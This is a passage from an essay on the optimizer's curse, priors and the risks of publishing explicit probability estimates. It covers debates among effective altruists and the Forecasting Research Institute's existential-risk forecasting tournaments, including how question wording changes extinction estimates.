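The choice can depend on the missing prior. In the example with estimates of 3 and 1.5, the well-studied option ranks first only if τ is below about 1.9. If τ is 3, the corrected estimates are about 2.1 for the speculative option and 1.5 for the well-studied one, so the speculative option ranks first again. Two people who agree on every estimate and its error can therefore fund different projects if they disagree about how much projects vary in general.

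Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, proposed relying on an intuitive prior. He thought his brain drew on far more information than he could name and justify, so writing the prior down could make it less accurate. Smith found this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, even if they can't defend the prior well. He thinks Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking and shouldn't call it Bayesian. Even if Smith is right about that, the advice could still be good.

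In the comments on Aird's post, Gooen responded to this problem by suggesting hierarchical models, which estimate the spread of true values from the options themselves. The variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², so if it is 5 and σ is 2, τ² must be 5 − 4 = 1. But this requires an accurate σ. If σ is really 2.2, τ² is only 0.16, and an estimate of 3 should shrink to about 0.1, not 0.6. titotal lists this among the practical obstacles, since evaluators see only a mixture of real differences and errors and can't easily separate them.

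Gooen conceded that no statistical method can turn very little data into a lot of confidence. Smith called the solution unworkable, but Gooen said he might instead say that it "results in a very wide amount of uncertainty". He still saw no better approach than approximating the mathematical ideal, or using another method that can be expected to come reasonably close to it. A very uncertain estimate is sometimes enough to make a decision. Someone who is sure that τ is below 1.9 can choose the well-studied option without knowing τ more precisely. If τ could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3, they are in the position DiGiovanni describes, where different defensible probabilities favour different actions.

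Smith joined the discussion in November 2020. He doubted that people could find out which methods work well on average, because that uncertainty is itself hard to express in probabilities. He thought that trusting one's gut or listening to experts might work in some situations, and that someone could then argue in hindsight that it had approximated the ideal. But he was sceptical of starting from the ideal and searching for methods that approximate it.

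Aird replied that nobody has to choose between Bayesian reasoning and intuition or expert opinion, because intuitions and expert opinions are data. An expert's assertion is evidence because experts are generally more likely to assert something if it is true, especially if they have had good feedback and have no incentive to mislead. Smith largely agreed in February 2021, but said that the line between collecting and processing data is often blurred. He thought they were talking past each other and did not continue the discussion. Aird is right that a Bayesian can use a gut feeling as evidence, but the Bayesian must also judge how reliable the feeling is. On questions where nobody has a track record, that judgement is as hard to defend as the prior.

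Ben-Haim also asks where the prior is supposed to come from, and offers a rule that doesn't need one. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable value *q* and prefers the option with the largest margin (V − *q*)/σ, which is how far the option can fall short of its estimate V and still deliver *q*, measured in units of its typical error σ. If *q* is 0.5, the margin is 1.25 for the speculative option and 2 for the well-studied one, so the rule favors the well-studied option. If *q* is above 1, it favors the speculative option. The rule suits someone who knows how much value is enough, but a donor who wants to do as much good as possible has no obvious *q*.

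### Does informal judgement escape the curse?

If the optimizer's curse affects people who avoid numbers just as much, it is no argument against explicit probabilities. Smith himself thinks informal choices are vulnerable to it. Someone may feel that a problem is very big and that funding a certain group has a small chance of solving it cheaply, and then compare that feeling with their feelings about other groups. The group they rate highest will tend to be one they have overrated.

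Smith added that informal thinking may reduce the risk when people consider an option from several perspectives. Aird guessed that this was because the errors partly cancel out, and replied that people could get the same benefit from several explicit models or several people's inputs. Averaging four independent estimates with σ = 2 gives an error of 1, which raises the weight in the example from 0.2 to 0.5, but averaging doesn't cancel errors that all four share. A commenter on the EA Forum's *[Link] The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) noted that a person who picks the option that looks good under the most models will tend to overestimate how many models really support it.

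titotal goes further and argues that ranking options by gut feeling makes the curse worse, because it introduces a new way to be wrong. That is too strong as a general rule. Klein's fire lieutenant had a more accurate feeling about the floor than any formula he could have written down. Intuition may also do some shrinking of its own, since many people simply don't believe it when they hear that one charity is a thousand times better than the rest, while a spreadsheet has no such check unless somebody builds it in. titotal didn't simulate human intuition, so his results can't settle the matter. Aird was "quite unsure" whether the curse was a downside of numbers in particular, and that still seems the right answer.

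GiveWell uses both calculation and judgement to assess deworming programmes. The evidence that deworming children raises their later income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment, and some critics find the results implausibly large. GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect by 0.13. That weight would be appropriate if the prior mean were 0 and the errors were about 2.6 times as large as the real differences between programmes. GiveWell makes no separate correction for the curse and thinks its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces it. titotal is not fully persuaded, because GiveWell still seems to assess each programme in isolation, but he thinks that adding another correction to the deworming figure would count the same problem twice.

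### A good choice at an inflated value

In *The optimizer's curse* (July 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that the curse is that a naive estimate of the total value of the optimizer's decisions is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad. Gelman had studied this with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, for cases in which someone makes many separate choices between two options and adds up the expected payoffs.

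Suppose a manager makes 100 such choices, each between two equally good options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate is too high by 0.56 on average, so the manager's total will be too high by about 56, even though none of the choices was a mistake. The inflated total can still lead to a bad decision about whether to fund the work. If all the options are worthless, a funder who is told to expect 56 and pays 30 loses all 30. This is another comparison in which one side has a larger error than the other, because the funder knows the cost but is uncertain about the benefit.

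### Ranking threats to humanity

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the argument to a researcher who ranks 100 threats by their chance of causing human extinction. The true chances start at one in ten million and follow a power law, under which threats become ten times rarer for every tenfold increase in danger. The errors multiply the true chance instead of adding to it, and about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth in either direction. titotal based that spread on how much experts disagree. The top-ranked threat typically appears to have a chance of around 1% when the real figure is nearer one in a million, and the median overestimate is a factor of 60,000.

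This result is alarming mainly because of the assumed power law. Under it, the chance that any of the 100 threats truly exceeds 1% is about one in a thousand, so the model almost rules out a serious threat before the researcher estimates anything. titotal acknowledges that no data exist on the true distribution and that the factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. The model also assumes that the researcher takes every estimate at face value. titotal's warning about the order of the list needs weaker assumptions. If the researcher doesn't allow for the larger errors in estimates based on thin evidence, threats such as extinction caused by AI have an unfair advantage over better-studied ones, such as asteroid strikes.

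## Published numbers and forecasts of existential risk

Aird took his last two downsides, anchoring and harm to reputation, from Jason Schukraft. Schukraft worked with Daniela Waldhorn on a Rethink Priorities project about whether invertebrates are sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad.

### Schukraft's case for keeping estimates private

The project ran from May 2018 to June 2019, and its four researchers were split two to two on whether publishing a probability of sentience for each group of animals was a good idea. As a compromise, Rethink Priorities published an unofficial opinion piece in November 2019 in which each researcher could explain their view and give estimates if they wished. Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford gave numbers, but Schukraft did not.

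Schukraft (2019), in *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience*, thought that his numbers would "steal the show" if he published them, because very few serious estimates existed. He found it hard to imagine anyone summarising the project, even to themselves, without mentioning that Rethink Priorities gave ants an X% chance of sentience. He saw this as a drawback of publishing, even though he expected his numbers to be better than those of the average effective altruist.

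Schukraft also worried that publishing probabilities of sentience could hurt Rethink Priorities' credibility with scientists, who don't publish such numbers. The organisation was new and non-academic, and it wanted to work with them. He admitted that he would partly share their suspicion of such estimates. When he reads that Latin America has a 16% chance of dominating the plant-based seafood market by 2025, he suspects that the author doesn't appreciate how complicated the question is.

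Aird took both worries seriously but replied that they apply most clearly to publishing numbers. Schukraft agreed that private estimates were useful, and thought anyone working on invertebrate sentience should write theirs down periodically to see how they change. Aird added in a footnote that people might also anchor on their own earlier numbers. He thought strong caveats would reduce anchoring but not eliminate it. He also thought a phrase like "very likely" can anchor people, though he guessed numbers do so more strongly.

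Anchoring on a number does harm only if the number is bad, but even a good number can damage the reputation of whoever gives it if the audience thinks nobody could know such a thing. Aird therefore thought reputation might justify acting in public as if some events had no probabilities. However, keeping estimates private prevents outsiders from criticising them. Avoiding numbers can also look bad, since people with a background in the hard sciences may find a purely qualitative argument "hand-wavey". Rethink Priorities later became more willing to publish numbers, and in 2023 it released estimates, with wide ranges, of how much welfare animals such as bees and silkworms can experience compared with humans.

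In a December 2021 comment, Nuño Sempere suggested that harm to reputation belongs to a larger category, "effects on others". Numbers may put off people who dislike them, making it harder to build a community. They may also show that work people believed in achieves very little. Sempere imagines organisers finding out that giving away books about effective altruism helps only by keeping the organisers themselves motivated, and then losing that motivation as a result. An accurate estimate would do harm in that case, although hiding it would mean carrying on with work that achieves little else. He also feared that people would build models as a ritual, without understanding their purpose.

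### The 2008 survey and Aird's database

Aird thought that a few published numbers were already influencing people who worked on existential risk. In an informal survey of researchers at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. According to a later paper, only 13 people took part. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the answers "likely highly subjective and unreliable". Yet when Aird posted his *Database of existential risk estimates* in 2020, he thought it likely that most of his readers had seen the survey's results, and he believed the results had played a part in his own change of career.

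He explained that people had little else to go on. He feared that they would anchor on the few estimates they knew and get caught in an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, and others then count their agreement as further support. As an invented example, suppose ten people would each have put the risk at 1%, but they have all read the 19% estimate and move halfway towards it. Each now says 10%, and they appear to have reached the same answer independently.

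Aird hoped that a large collection of estimates would anchor readers in different directions, so that the effects would partly cancel out. He also began the post with a blank spreadsheet, so that readers could write down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's. The spreadsheet probably protects better against anchoring, because the estimates in the database are not independent. Aird pointed out that most of us have already seen some of them and that the people who make them tend to be especially worried about existential risk. If most of the estimates are too high, collecting more of them won't help. A colleague at Convergence Analysis added that poor estimates might swamp better ones.

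Aird expected the same thing to happen with the estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%. Anecdotal evidence suggests it did. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, is an interview with an economist who helped run a large forecasting tournament in 2022. Karger recalled that some experts in the tournament said they were basing their forecasts on Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that Ord's estimates were just "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence.

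### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts in private, then debated them in online teams, with cash prizes for useful explanations. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the institute reported that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% and 9%.

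The groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts initially gave a 6% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. After four months of discussion, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger wasn't sure that debate had caused even this change, since AI was also in the news at the time. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that the discussion had not materially moved either side.

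These figures are still subject to the problems Aird had named. The background material for participants included any earlier expert estimates, so participants could have anchored on them. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, some of the gap between the two groups reflects who took part.

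### Asking for "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave answers between those of the two groups. It then questioned people from the same sample again. This time it showed them about ten events with known chances, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to state the risk by filling in the X in "1 in X". The table gives the median answers.

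| Group | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, first survey | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, with examples and "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' median estimate of the probability of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. With a world population of eight billion, that is a drop from 400 million expected deaths to about 530. Any plausible cost-benefit analysis would recommend different policies for the two estimates.

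Because the institute made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which of them mattered. One commenter thought that percentages lead people to choose numbers between 1 and 99. Another thought that the examples of very rare events had lowered the answers, and suggested showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds for common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

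A follow-up offers some support for the second explanation. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that those people may be badly calibrated, or they may be trying to say that they think the risk is very low. If they meant only that, the words "very low" would have expressed their view just as well, and a number with six zeros suggests a precision they never intended.

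By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A smaller effect is plausible, but even one a thousand times smaller could leave their figures far too high.

Rodriguez found it unnerving that the wording of a question could matter more than anyone's arguments. Karger thought it was a reason to do more research. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but researchers can ask about rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from bee stings, and see which way of asking gets the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that the method makes a difference.

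### How the forecasts have done so far

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

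Although this seems to favor the experts, who were also the more worried group, they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were less accurate about the cost of clean hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. The typical participant was much more accurate than the public but no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

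The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Karger had expected an unclear result, because people who disagreed sharply about extinction had often made similar forecasts for the next few years. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys repeatedly. Even careful forecasters can misreport what a number means. After the panel launched in November 2025, the institute had to correct an error in *Introducing LEAP* (2025) about a question that involved predicting other people's predictions.

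The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's newest results on catastrophic risk, from a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These figures include catastrophes that most people survive, so they are not comparable with the 2022 figure of 3% for extinction. Giving two conditional figures is more useful than giving a single average, because readers can apply their own view of how fast AI is progressing, but it doesn't make either figure easier to check.

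### Are the numbers fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions. But they think that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to those people, and that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI in this way.

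Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible justifications for estimates of extinction risk from AI. The first is past events. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough. The second is theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons, they found mostly the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

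They think a good track record would not help much, because the usual scores barely penalize overestimating tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who always states the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would come out ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

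These figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions and disagree on only 1% of them. If both answer the same questions, and all the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about a thousand questions are enough. Karger's tests on rare events could therefore expose people who say 1% when they should say something much smaller. But the number of questions needed grows as the chances shrink, and catching someone who never gives a chance below one in a million would take about ten million questions. Answering questions about bee stings well also would not show that a person can judge the risk from AI.

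Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some in the AI safety community treat a high "p(doom)" (probability of disaster) as a sign of commitment. Published medians could make this worse. The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts of long-run risks, since nobody could score those forecasts directly. In a similar future tournament, a participant could do well by slightly adjusting the published median. Forecasts might then converge without anyone learning anything new, which is very close to the cascade Aird feared.

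Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think a number communicates much to a policymaker. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of disaster at 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. Khan's answer shows that people can use a number as loosely as the vague phrases Aird objected to, although others could notice the misunderstanding because she gave a number.

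Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they can be so confident about what would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and why a policy shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. This is a good objection. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom, but that is a principle about government and doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts.

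Another reader argued that better forecasting alone would not tell policymakers how much a particular policy would change the risk, because a single probability of extinction already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If everyone expected us to deflect a dangerous asteroid, the forecast would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect it.

Karger makes a more modest case for the numbers than the one Narayanan and Kapoor attack. He thinks people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but seldom say how big they think it is. Published forecasts give them a starting point, even if both the experts and the superforecasters are wrong, because anyone can then say that they are more or less worried than those groups and explain why. He compares this with the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. The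 comparison is a little generous, because inflation forecasts can be checked regularly against the actual figures.

A later project by the institute gives better support for his view. It brought together 22 people in two equal groups, one that put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work, they had hardly changed their estimates. But both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of disasters that included the death of half of humanity, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. The wider definition accounts for some of this agreement, but much of the dispute seems to be about when AI will become dangerous, which the labels "worried" and "sceptical"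 would not have shown.
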